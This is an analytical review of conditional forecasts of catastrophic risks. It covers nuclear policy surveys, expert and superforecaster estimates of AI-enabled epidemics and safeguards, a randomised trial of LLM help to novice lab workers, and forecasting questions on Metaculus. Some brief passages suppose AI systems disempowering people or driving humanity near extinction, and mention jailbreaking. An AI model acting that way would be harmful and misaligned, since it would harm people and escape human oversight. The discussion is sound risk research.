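Williams and colleagues also asked how likely each policy was to be implemented, both without special funding and if a nonprofit team received $500 million to promote it. Assuming the grant, the median expert's estimate rose from 15% to 30% for failsafe reviews and from 15% to 25% for the network. The median superforecaster's estimate rose from 7% to 10% for failsafe reviews and from 10% to 18% for the network.

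The grant's effect on risk is the increase in the chance of adoption multiplied by the reduction that adoption would bring. By the experts' estimates, failsafe reviews would remove 20% of a 5% risk, or one percentage point, and the grant makes the reviews 15 points more likely, so it removes 0.15 points of risk. The network would remove 1.25 points and the grant makes it ten points more likely, so it removes 0.125 points. By the superforecasters' estimates, the grant removes 0.003 points if it funds failsafe reviews (3% of 0.1) and 0.012 if it funds the network (8% of 0.15). Funding the reviews therefore reduces risk more by the experts' estimates, but funding the network reduces it four times as much by the superforecasters' estimates.

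The experts' preference depends on which medians go into the calculation. The first row of the next table repeats the figures above. The second uses the published reductions in points instead of multiplying the baseline by a percentage. The third uses the median factor by which participants said the grant would raise the chance of adoption. Among experts, this factor was 1.5 for the reviews and 1.4 for the network; among superforecasters, it was 1.4 and 1.3. Using the factor changes the experts' result for the reviews because 1.5 times 15% is 22.5%, well short of the 30% that the median expert gave with funding.

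| Points of risk removed by the grant | Experts, reviews | Experts, network | Superforecasters, reviews | Superforecasters, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline × share of risk removed | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.0030 | 0.0120 |
| Published reduction in points | 0.075 | 0.085 | 0.0030 | 0.0080 |
| Median funding multiplier | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.0028 | 0.0045 |

The network ranks first among superforecasters by every method, but among experts it ranks second, first or tied, depending on the method. Each median may come from a different person, and multiplying medians can misrepresent what most participants think. Suppose one expert thinks a policy would do nothing, but that the grant would raise its chance of adoption by 20 points. Another thinks the policy would remove four points of risk, but that no amount of money would get it adopted. A third expects the policy to remove one point of risk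 and the grant to raise its chance of adoption by ten points. Multiplying the median effect by the median gain in adoption suggests that the grant removes 0.1 points of risk. But two of the three experts think the grant would achieve nothing, so the median of their individual results is zero. A better method is to multiply each participant's answers separately and then summarise the results.

Participants ranked nine policies, including three specific to the region they had chosen, by where they would like the $500 million to go. They took into account each policy's effect, its chance of adoption and the difference the money would make. On average, both groups ranked the network above failsafe reviews, at 2.9 against 3.5 among experts and 2.4 against 3.3 among superforecasters. These rankings are better evidence of which grant participants preferred than any product of medians. They do not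 show how much better the network is, and some people may have given weight to benefits other than preventing a catastrophe.

The calculation is approximate even for one person's estimates. Participants estimated each policy's effect as if work on it started immediately, but estimated its chance of adoption for a date three years later. A policy that starts then has less time to work before 2045, which lowers its benefit. Correcting for the chance of adoption that the baseline already includes raises the figures for the experts' two leading policies by about 18% and leaves their order unchanged.

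The choice between the two groups' forecasts matters much more. If a catastrophe means exactly 10 million deaths, a reduction of 0.15 points prevents 15,000 deaths on average, at about $33,000 each, the most favourable figure in the table. If failsafe reviews reduce the risk by 0.003 points, as the superforecasters estimated, the grant prevents 300 deaths on average, at about $1.7 million each. A funder comparing nuclear policy with malaria prevention could reach opposite conclusions depending on whose forecasts they used.

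Williams and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of the benefit could come from preventing wars that kill far more people than their threshold of 10 million. Dust and smoke from a nuclear war might block enough sunlight to cause famine, which could raise the death toll to many times that number. A policy that prevents the largest wars would then do more good than one that prevents smaller ones, even if both reduce the chance of crossing the threshold by the same amount. The figures of $33,000 and $1.7 million are therefore useful mainly for showing how much the estimate depends on the forecasters.

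### Reciprocal scores

The main question cannot resolve before 2045 unless a catastrophe happens, so Williams and colleagues also asked participants to predict the median expert's baseline and the median expert's forecasts for five events that could happen by 2030. They then ranked participants by how close their predictions were.

Superforecasters predicted the experts' median baseline forecast better than experts did, although the superforecasters' own forecasts were much lower. The gap between the groups therefore does not seem to come simply from superforecasters misunderstanding what experts thought. Experts were better at predicting what other experts would say about particular events.

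Reciprocal scores were inconsistent evidence about which experts to trust. On the baseline question, the third of experts who predicted their colleagues worst had a median forecast of 25%, against 2% for the best third and 0.5% for the middle third. This may not be a good reason to discount the most worried experts, because a person with an unusual opinion who assumes that others share it will guess the median badly whether or not the opinion is right. On the questions about events, however, the experts who predicted their colleagues best tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe. A researcher who gave more weight to experts with good reciprocal scores could therefore lower or raise the group's estimate, depending on which questions she used.

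The same reversal appears in forecasts of whether governments would adopt the policies. Experts who were good at predicting colleagues' views on events thought adoption more likely, while experts who were good at predicting the baseline thought it less likely. Reciprocal scores did not correlate significantly with estimates of how well the policies would work. Weighting by these scores could therefore change a grant's estimated value by changing the estimated chance of adoption, but would probably leave the estimated effect of the policy about the same.

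Participants did not predict each other's estimates of the policies' effects, a test that Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed in 2022. A future survey could add such questions with little extra effort.

### Following a crisis step by step

The nuclear survey asked about war anywhere in the world over two decades. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) instead asked how particular crises might grow into nuclear war. In 2024 they held three one-day workshops about US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each workshop had 12 to 14 participants, including skilled forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on the countries involved.

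Each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029. Each crisis began with 25 deaths, but they differed in who had died, who had acted first and whether the violence was intentional. Participants estimated the probability that each crisis would cross each of six successive thresholds, given that it had crossed the previous one. The early thresholds were another 100 deaths, an adversary putting its nuclear forces on alert, an adversary using a nuclear weapon in the region, and the United States using one. Participants could also estimate the chance of skipping thresholds, such as an adversary using a nuclear weapon without an alert. They discussed what might cause each step but kept their estimates private so that nobody would copy a confident colleague.

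Kwong and colleagues found extreme uncertainty in the estimates. They attribute most of it to real disagreement about how wars escalate, and say forecasting was useful for exposing that disagreement. Forecasters had also disagreed widely in March 2022, when eight people with excellent forecasting records estimated the chance that a Russian nuclear weapon would kill a person in London in the following month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

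Breaking a forecast into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it also compounds their differences, even when no estimate for a single step sounds extreme. If one person gives a crisis a 50% chance of crossing each of six thresholds in turn and another gives it 20%, the first puts the chance of crossing all six at 1.6% and the second at 0.0064%, almost 250 times lower.

Kwong and colleagues thought the results suggested that governments neglect efforts to make nuclear alerts less likely and to ease the pressure to escalate after a first nuclear strike. In a simple chain, halving the probability of any step halves the probability of reaching the end, whatever that step's initial probability. So the estimates alone do not show which step a government should work on. That depends on which step a policy can change most and whether a crisis could skip it. If adversaries can easily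 use a nuclear weapon without first putting their forces on alert, preventing alerts will achieve less than the chain implies. A crisis communications network might help at several steps.

### Safeguards against AI-assisted epidemics

Researchers have asked forecasters to assume that a biological risk has grown and then estimate how far policies would contain it. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters. LLMs are large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Participants estimated how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%.

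Participants then considered 13 scenarios in which AI models had gained some ability relevant to biology. The median expert raised the forecast from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. A coherent forecaster with these two numbers could give AI at most a 20% chance of reaching that level by the assumed date, early 2026, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the whole baseline. A model had already matched the virologists by April 2025.

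The researchers also asked participants to suppose that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if two kinds of safeguard were also in place. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, one was a requirement that companies keep their most advanced models private and prevent "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into breaking its rules. The other was a law in major economies requiring companies that make DNA or RNA to order to check their customers and look for suspicious requests.

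The relative risk is 0.4% divided by 1.25%, or 0.32, so the median forecasts imply that the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the risk. They remove 89% of the extra risk that AI creates in the scenario, leaving the total risk a third higher than the original baseline. If each epidemic kills at least 100,000 people, the reduction prevents at least 850 deaths on average in the year. This is a much larger proportional effect than any single policy has in the nuclear survey, perhaps because the safeguards target a specific new danger in the scenario.

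The 0.4% applies only if companies and governments adopt both measures and the measures work. A funder would have to multiply the benefit by the chance of adoption, as in the nuclear calculation, and by the chance that AI gives ordinary people this ability at all. If that chance were 10% and a campaign raised the chance of adoption by ten percentage points, the campaign would reduce the annual risk by 0.0085 percentage points. The headline figure also combines safeguards on AI with screening by DNA companies, so a legislator cannot tell from it how much a screening law would add to what AI companies do.

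The median expert forecast a 1.25% risk if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus and a 1.5% risk if AI does well on a test, even though the first ability seems more dangerous. Doing well on the test may suggest that a model could also help skilled people with worse pathogens, or the difference may not mean much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later survey about a laboratory trial of AI assistance. Forecasters expected the risk of a large outbreak to be twice as high if the trial showed a fivefold improvement in people's laboratory skills. They evidently saw laboratory skill as one of several barriers.

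Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled those barriers explicitly. He estimated how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, how often an attack would cause an epidemic, and how many people would die. He considered only individuals and very small groups. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make viruses as complex as influenza, and also helps with planning an attack. This raises the annual chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and adds an average of 12,000 deaths a year.

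Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, close to Righetti's estimates and with a similar proportional increase. The agreement is some reassurance, but they were responding to his model and could have repeated its mistakes. His range for the risk with AI assistance is also very wide, from 0.15% to 13% a year. A model like this is useful for policy because analysts can add a safeguard at the step it affects. Screening DNA orders, for instance, would lower the share of people who succeed without changing the number who try.

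The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that participants in a January 2026 meeting converged on layers of defence that included safeguards on AI models, control of access to them and screening of DNA orders. They also thought that uncertain data and the hands-on knowledge involved in laboratory work made it hard to set credible baselines. Their agreement on defences supports the direction of the 2025 survey's result, though they would hesitate over its numbers.

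### Asking the same questions about AI policies

The biological package includes a rule for AI companies, but the outcome being forecast is an epidemic. A researcher could use the nuclear survey's design to ask how a pause in AI development, a licensing system or compulsory audits would change the risk of an AI catastrophe more generally. The researcher would describe each policy with a completion date, ask respondents to estimate only its causal effect, and ask separately how likely governments were to adopt it.

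The descriptions would need more detail than those of the nuclear policies. A forecaster who imagines a pause only in the United States might raise her estimate of the risk because she expects developers elsewhere to overtake it. If she imagines a worldwide pause that governments can verify, she might halve her estimate. A question about "a pause" would mix these answers, and the median could be close to no effect even if every forecaster expected a pause to change the risk. A question about audits should specify who carries them out and what happens to a model that fails.

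Suppose that a $500 million campaign raised the chance of an audit law from 20% to 30%, and that the law would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth. With the worried group's median risk of 20% from the 2023 debate, the campaign would remove 0.2 percentage points of risk, more than the experts forecast for either nuclear grant. With the sceptics' median of 0.12%, it would remove 0.0012 percentage points, less than the superforecasters forecast for either grant. The two estimates for the campaign differ only because the groups' baseline risks differ. An AI catastrophe could also be far worse than 10 million deaths, so a funder would have to decide how much worse before comparing the campaign with the grants.

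### How officials and researchers have used such numbers

Estimates of the probability of nuclear war have influenced governments, although the best-documented examples come from intelligence agencies. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's report that in autumn 2022 American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The estimate apparently led the United States to start a diplomatic campaign to warn Russia of the consequences. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, acknowledged that such fears were part of why the United States had been reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons, and said that even a rise in the risk from 5% to 15% would be serious.

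The Kherson figure was a conditional forecast with the same weaknesses as those in surveys. Nobody could check it, because Russia withdrew from the city that November without its troops being encircled. The officials also had to decide whether an encirclement would itself provoke a nuclear strike or would be a sign that Russia was already losing the war. Discouraging Ukraine from encircling the troops would reduce the risk in the first case but might only delay the danger in the second.

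Some companies' safety rules have thresholds that a forecast could trigger. Righetti values the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his scenario at about $100 billion, which he says would meet the definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's framework for deciding which AI abilities require safeguards. At that rate, about $8 million per death, his range for total yearly deaths with AI assistance, from 1,200 to 305,000, is equivalent to $10 billion to $2.5 trillion. A company could not use the central estimate to tell whether a model is just above or just below the threshold, but it could use the range to argue for safeguards, since the harm might be 25 times the threshold. Righetti offers the estimates to inform such decisions and does not make one himself.

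Economists have also used forecasts from the 2022 tournament. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of scientific progress against the chance that it makes pandemics more likely. To estimate the yearly pandemic risk in a world like today's, it first removes the chance that humanity goes extinct for other reasons or that AI transforms society. These chances add up to 3.65% for superforecasters and 30.1% for experts, with AI accounting for 25 points of the experts' total. The paper notes that its experts on AI and on biosecurity were different people, so the 30.1% may not describe what either group believes.

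## What happened when nearer-term questions were answered

No one can yet score forecasts of an epidemic in 2028 or a nuclear war before 2045, but several of the nearer-term questions that forecasters connected to such disasters now have answers. Researchers can use these answers to see who forecast the nearer-term questions well. By asking the same people again, researchers can also check whether those forecasters revised their forecasts of the disaster as they had said they would.

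The best-documented case is a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work of making a virus. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025. Before the results were out, the institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how well the beginners would do and how likely a large outbreak was.

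### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. Participants received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques or told them which materials they needed. To succeed on the main measure, a participant had to keep human cells growing over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus of a type used in gene therapy.

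Five people succeeded without AI and four succeeded with it. The table compares these results with the median forecasts. The last column shows the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

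The superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The samples were small, though. When the institute resampled the forecasters at random, this order held more than 75% of the time. The gap between the superforecasters and the two groups of experts combined was not statistically significant (p = 0.73 without AI and 0.24 with it).

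A policymaker deciding whether to restrict AI models would care more about how much AI changes the success rate than about how many beginners succeed. The virologists forecast that change better than the superforecasters did. Their median forecasts imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double the rate. The ratio of two medians may not match any one person's view, but the reversal shows that forecasting the baseline and forecasting the effect are separate skills, and a study of interventions needs people who can forecast the effect.

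The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to settle who was right about the effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes every ratio in the table. The trial gives stronger evidence about the success rate with AI. If AI had given each beginner a 27% chance of success, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur about one time in a million. The forecast for the group without AI was less clearly wrong, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

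On other measures, AI seemed to help a little. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, including 69% against 55% for growing cells. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. So the forecasters may have been right that AI helps and wrong mainly about how much.

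Part of the reason is that the models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and suggested unsuitable materials. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, researchers at SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found frequent wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Over the eight weeks, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with it became less confident that it was helping. Like the participants without AI, the forecasters overestimated the help, and most of them also had to imagine it.

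Scale Labs, which worked with SecureBio and university researchers, reports that beginners with AI consistently did much better than beginners with only internet search on biosecurity tasks done on a computer, and beat trained experts on several of them. A forecaster who used those results to predict laboratory skill would have expected a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found.

### How the outbreak forecasts changed

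Active Site also wanted forecasters to record in advance how different trial results would change their estimates of outbreak risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's account gives the median forecasts before and after the results but does not compare each person's actual revision with the revision they had predicted. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether people know how an indicator will affect their views.

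In the first survey, 77 forecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. If the people who changed their minds were equally likely to go up or down, a split at least as uneven as 26 to nine would happen less than 1% of the time. But a change in who answers can move the median by as much as the trial did. According to a footnote in the institute's account, another difference between 0.2% and 0.3% arose because one median covered all 77 forecasters and the other covered only the 65 who answered twice.

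The trial result may not be the only reason forecasters revised their answers. Before answering again, they also learned what the others had predicted, and three months had passed. The institute identified the 15 people who had forecast the trial most accurately. Six of them (40%) lowered their outbreak forecast, the same share as in the whole group. This suggests that surprise at the result was not the only cause, since the people it surprised least should have lowered their forecasts less often. A comparison group that answered again without learning the results would have separated the effect of the trial from everything else.

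A different set of forecasts allows a rough comparison. The institute asked people to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median forecast of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. The question assumed that 5% would still succeed without AI, so the 25% case would be a fivefold benefit.

These answers imply that learning that the success rate is about 5% rather than 25% should cut forecasters' estimates of the risk by more than half. The median forecaster had expected 27% in the 2025 trial, learned that the figure was 5.2%, and cut their estimate by a third. People may have reacted less than their hypothetical answers suggest. However, a 25% success rate in 2026 would also mean that AI had improved very quickly since the first trial, which is more alarming than the same rate in 2025. The revisions were roughly in line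 with the hypothetical answers, but the evidence is too weak to show that they matched.

The initial forecasts were also inconsistent. The median forecaster gave a baseline of 0.3% while expecting a 27% success rate, but gave 0.7% when asked to assume a 25% success rate in the repeat. Someone whose baseline fully reflected what they expected from the trial should have started with a higher forecast and then lowered it more. Evidently, people who forecast an indicator and a disaster in the same survey do not always connect the two until they are asked to.

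Forecasters agreed more after learning the results. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and half of the forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. For a repeat in 2030, the median was 11%. The narrow range for 2026 doesn't make the forecast precise, because even if the true rate were exactly 7%, the result from a group of 77 people would typically differ from it by about three percentage points. Forecasters may also have converged as much because they saw one another's answers as because of the trial.

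### A threshold that AI crossed early

One indicator in the biological-risk survey by Williams, Righetti and colleagues had a much more alarming outcome. The median expert had put the yearly risk of a large epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the survey's thresholds, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

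The experts' own conditional forecasts implied that their median estimate should rise about fivefold. The institute's summary of the study mentions no second survey of the same people, so it doesn't show whether anyone's forecast changed. The closest substitute is the survey about the laboratory trial, which the institute ran after announcing the virology result in July 2025. Its 77 forecasters gave a median baseline of 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts had given before the news, although the later question covered a wider range of disasters. An outbreak could qualify by causing $1 trillion of damage without killing 100,000 people.

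The later forecasters and the earlier experts were different people, so the matching figures do not prove that individuals failed to revise their forecasts. But if the later forecasters had accepted the earlier experts' reasoning, their baseline would have been closer to 1.5%. They may not have known about the result, or may have disagreed about what it meant.

Someone who expects AI to match top virologists in 2032 may picture it also having the other abilities it could have by then, such as planning long projects and guiding a beginner through hands-on lab work. The survey question specified early 2026, but it is hard to imagine one ability arriving several years early without imagining others arriving early too. When a model passed the test in 2025 without most of those abilities, the news was less alarming than the forecasters had pictured. The laboratory trial supports this interpretation.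 Hong and colleagues chose models that performed well on biology tests, but they gave beginners little measurable help with the three core tasks.

A less flattering explanation is that people tend to think less of a test once a machine passes it. Without a record of what the experts thought the test measured, we can't tell whether they did this or learned that the test was a poor indicator. Researchers could ask forecasters in advance which facts would make them dismiss a positive result. For example, a forecaster might say she would dismiss it if beginners still failed in the laboratory. If they did, she could leave her estimate at 0.3% without changing her criteria after the fact.

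The difference matters to a government that wants to use indicators as triggers for new rules. If the trigger for mandatory checks on DNA orders had been AI matching the virologists, the government would have had to act in spring 2025, about five years earlier than most of the experts expected. It could have justified acting with the experts' 1.5% estimate, but might have had trouble finding forecasters who still believed it.

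### Near-term accuracy and views on extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ended in October 2022, and nobody collected revised forecasts from its participants as the questions resolved. So its results can show who was accurate, but not whether the outcomes changed anyone's mind. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

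All the forecaster groups underestimated progress in AI, and superforecasters underestimated it most. The questions covered MMLU, a test of knowledge; QuALITY, a test of reading; MATH, a set of mathematics problems; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups had given to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
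|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by between two and four to one. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the groups would favour the experts by about 65 to one.

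The experts' better forecasts of AI progress don't show that they are also more likely to be right about extinction from AI, which worried them far more than it worried the superforecasters. The same experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology, where progress was slower than expected. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, the experts' median forecast was 0.60 million tonnes a year, the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, but only AI changed quickly.

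Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations. Superforecasters and experts were both much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. But individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that assumed either no change or a continuation of current trends. These rules were hard to beat because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Nobody can apply such rules to a policy that no government has tried, so these results provide little evidence about whether people forecast the effects of new policies better than a formula would.

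The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. This is somewhat reassuring for the policy studies, which rely on medians. But there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and the median did not beat the trend.

The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their forecasts of disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. Participants who did well on the near-term questions were about as worried about extinction as the others.

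The lack of correlation is weaker evidence against a connection than it appears. If participants differed little in skill, 38 questions would mostly rank them by luck, and that ranking would not correlate with anything. The finding does mean that the argument about AI can't be settled by trusting whichever side had the better score. Another set of questions resolves in 2030 and may separate the participants more. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

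### Nuclear forecasts after 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and well-educated generalists to forecast world politics over 5, 10 and 25 years. By 2022 the 25-year questions had resolved, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. One set of questions, used in both years, covered which countries would openly become nuclear powers. Another, used only in 1997, covered which borders would change through war, negotiation or secession.

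Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists (lower is better). When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against 0.092 for non-specialists. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science of building a bomb is better understood than the politics of secession.

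Only 13 people took part in the study in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues had also chosen questions about things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. Still, the result is rare evidence that some people can forecast some political events decades ahead.

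In 1997 the forecasters also gave the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Nuclear proliferation looks like an obvious indicator of this distant disaster. The table shows the average forecasts, and what each group would have forecast if it had assumed that the risk in the first ten years would stay constant.

| Period | Specialists | Specialists, constant risk | Others | Others, constant risk |
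|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the specialists scored better than the others on the first two questions. This provides little evidence about their judgement. The specialists had given an 89% chance to 25 years without nuclear war and the others had given 82%, so the outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely under the specialists' forecast. If a war had broken out in the first decade, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73.

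The two groups gave nearly the same 100-year forecasts, so the forecasters' record cannot help anyone choose between their views of the next century. The agreement may be partly a mistake. If the others thought the risk would continue at its starting level, they would have had to give about 75% for a century (last column), but they gave 42%. They may have expected the world to become safer, but Tetlock and colleagues found that most forecasters in the study adjusted too little for longer periods. People can agree about the long term because they haven't thought through what their short-term forecasts imply, which is a reason for caution about the similar convergence between AI sceptics and worried participants.

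Forecasters' expectations about proliferation were almost unrelated to their expectations of nuclear war, with correlations from −0.07 to 0.15. But those who thought a balance of nuclear threats could easily break down gave much higher chances of war, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.77 in absolute value. So their long-range forecasts of war depended mostly on a general theory of deterrence that no near-term question tested. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the two beliefs might matter in combination, since the spread of nuclear weapons is more frightening to someone who thinks deterrence is fragile, but they had too few forecasters to check.

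### The link between the indicator and the disaster

A conditional forecast depends on a judgement about how the indicator is connected to the disaster, so a good record of forecasting the indicator is not enough. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters in 1997 who consider whether North Korea will be a nuclear power within ten years.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
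|---|---|---|
| North Korea survives the ten years | 20% | 90% |
| It becomes a nuclear power, if it survives | 90% | 20% |
| It becomes a nuclear power | 18% | 18% |

Both forecasters reach 18% by multiplying the first two rows. North Korea survived and tested a bomb in 2006. The second forecaster has an excellent Brier score of 0.01 on whether the country would survive, and the first has a poor one of 0.64. Their scores are reversed on whether a surviving North Korea would build a bomb. Both score 0.67 on the overall forecast.

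Suppose that North Korea's survival is the indicator, and the bomb is a catastrophe whose outcome nobody can check yet. A researcher who judged the two forecasters by their record on the indicator would trust the second, whose conditional forecast is badly wrong. After learning that the country had survived, the second forecaster might revise from 18% to 20%, exactly as promised. This would show that the forecaster was coherent and sincere, but the new forecast would still be far too low. The first forecaster would be wrong about the indicator, but would then revise from 18% to 90% and be right about the bomb.

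The laboratory trial is a real example of the same difficulty. The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, but the trial did not test their beliefs about how laboratory skill affects outbreaks. To cause an outbreak, someone would have to go from the trial's tasks to making a dangerous virus, want to release it, avoid being caught and infect enough people to start an epidemic. Most forecasters thought success in the trial was strongly associated with the ability to make influenza virus, but their forecasts implied a weaker link to the risk of an outbreak. By their estimates, ten times as many successes would raise that risk only about fourfold.

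Researchers could test some of these steps. A longer trial with a harmless virus would show whether people who manage the three core tasks can complete a whole procedure. Records of past attacks and of people caught planning them provide some evidence about how many people would try an attack. There are too few examples of the last steps, from a release to an epidemic, to check a forecaster's probabilities.

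An intervention acts on a particular step, so an error about that step leads to an error about the intervention. Suppose a government accepts that a 25% success rate would double the risk of an outbreak, and spends heavily on keeping AI from teaching laboratory skills. If the main limit on outbreaks is that very few people want to cause one, the extra skill hardly matters and the safeguard prevents much less than the forecasts implied. The government would have been misled even if its forecasters had predicted the success rate perfectly.

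## Conditional questions on public platforms, in markets and for AI forecasters

The invited panels in these studies answered once or twice and then disbanded. On a public forecasting site, anyone can answer a conditional question and revise their answer when the news changes. Such questions cost researchers very little and could in principle keep estimates of a policy's effect up to date for decades.

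### Conditional pairs on Metaculus

Metaculus introduced conditional pairs in February 2023 (Metaculus, 2023). Each pair links two questions already on the site, a parent that supplies the condition and a child that supplies the outcome. In the announcement's example, the parent was whether Microsoft's Bing would have at least 5% of the search engine market in March 2024, and the child was whether the market value of Google's owner, Alphabet, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. The community's forecast that Alphabet would fall below $1 trillion was 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it did not.

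When the parent resolves, Metaculus keeps only the forecast for the branch that happened. If Bing fell short, Metaculus would score the 44% like any other forecast once the child resolved. It would never score the 56% or the 12-point gap between the two forecasts, and the gap is what someone interested in Bing's effect would most want to check.

Metaculus suggests choosing conditional pairs in which the parent causes the child, or in which some other factor drives both. It also calls the pairs a step towards measuring the impact of policy decisions, but a pair linked only by a shared cause cannot measure that impact.

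### A pair about AI and extinction

In August 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute posted the best questions from McCaslin and colleagues on Metaculus. The ultimate question in the series is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. The series also has four indicator questions and four conditional pairs that connect them to the ultimate question.

One pair starts from Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, which covers AI systems that keep many people from money, voting, travel or the internet. In January 2025, 16 people had answered it and the community forecast was 7.9%. The child question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), had 76 forecasters and a community forecast of 2% in October 2025. A coherent forecaster who accepts both figures can put the risk of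 a collapse that severe at no more than 25% if the disempowerment happens (2% divided by 7.9%) and no more than 2.2% if it does not. A forecast above 2.2% is therefore coherent only in the branch where the disempowerment happens, which has about an 8% chance of being scored.

The institute's questions also appear on Manifold, where people trade with play money. In May 2026, Manifold's *Conditional on the following events*, a market on the series' ultimate question, priced extinction at 34% if the disempowerment happened and 8% if it did not. Two people had traded a total of 230 units of play money.

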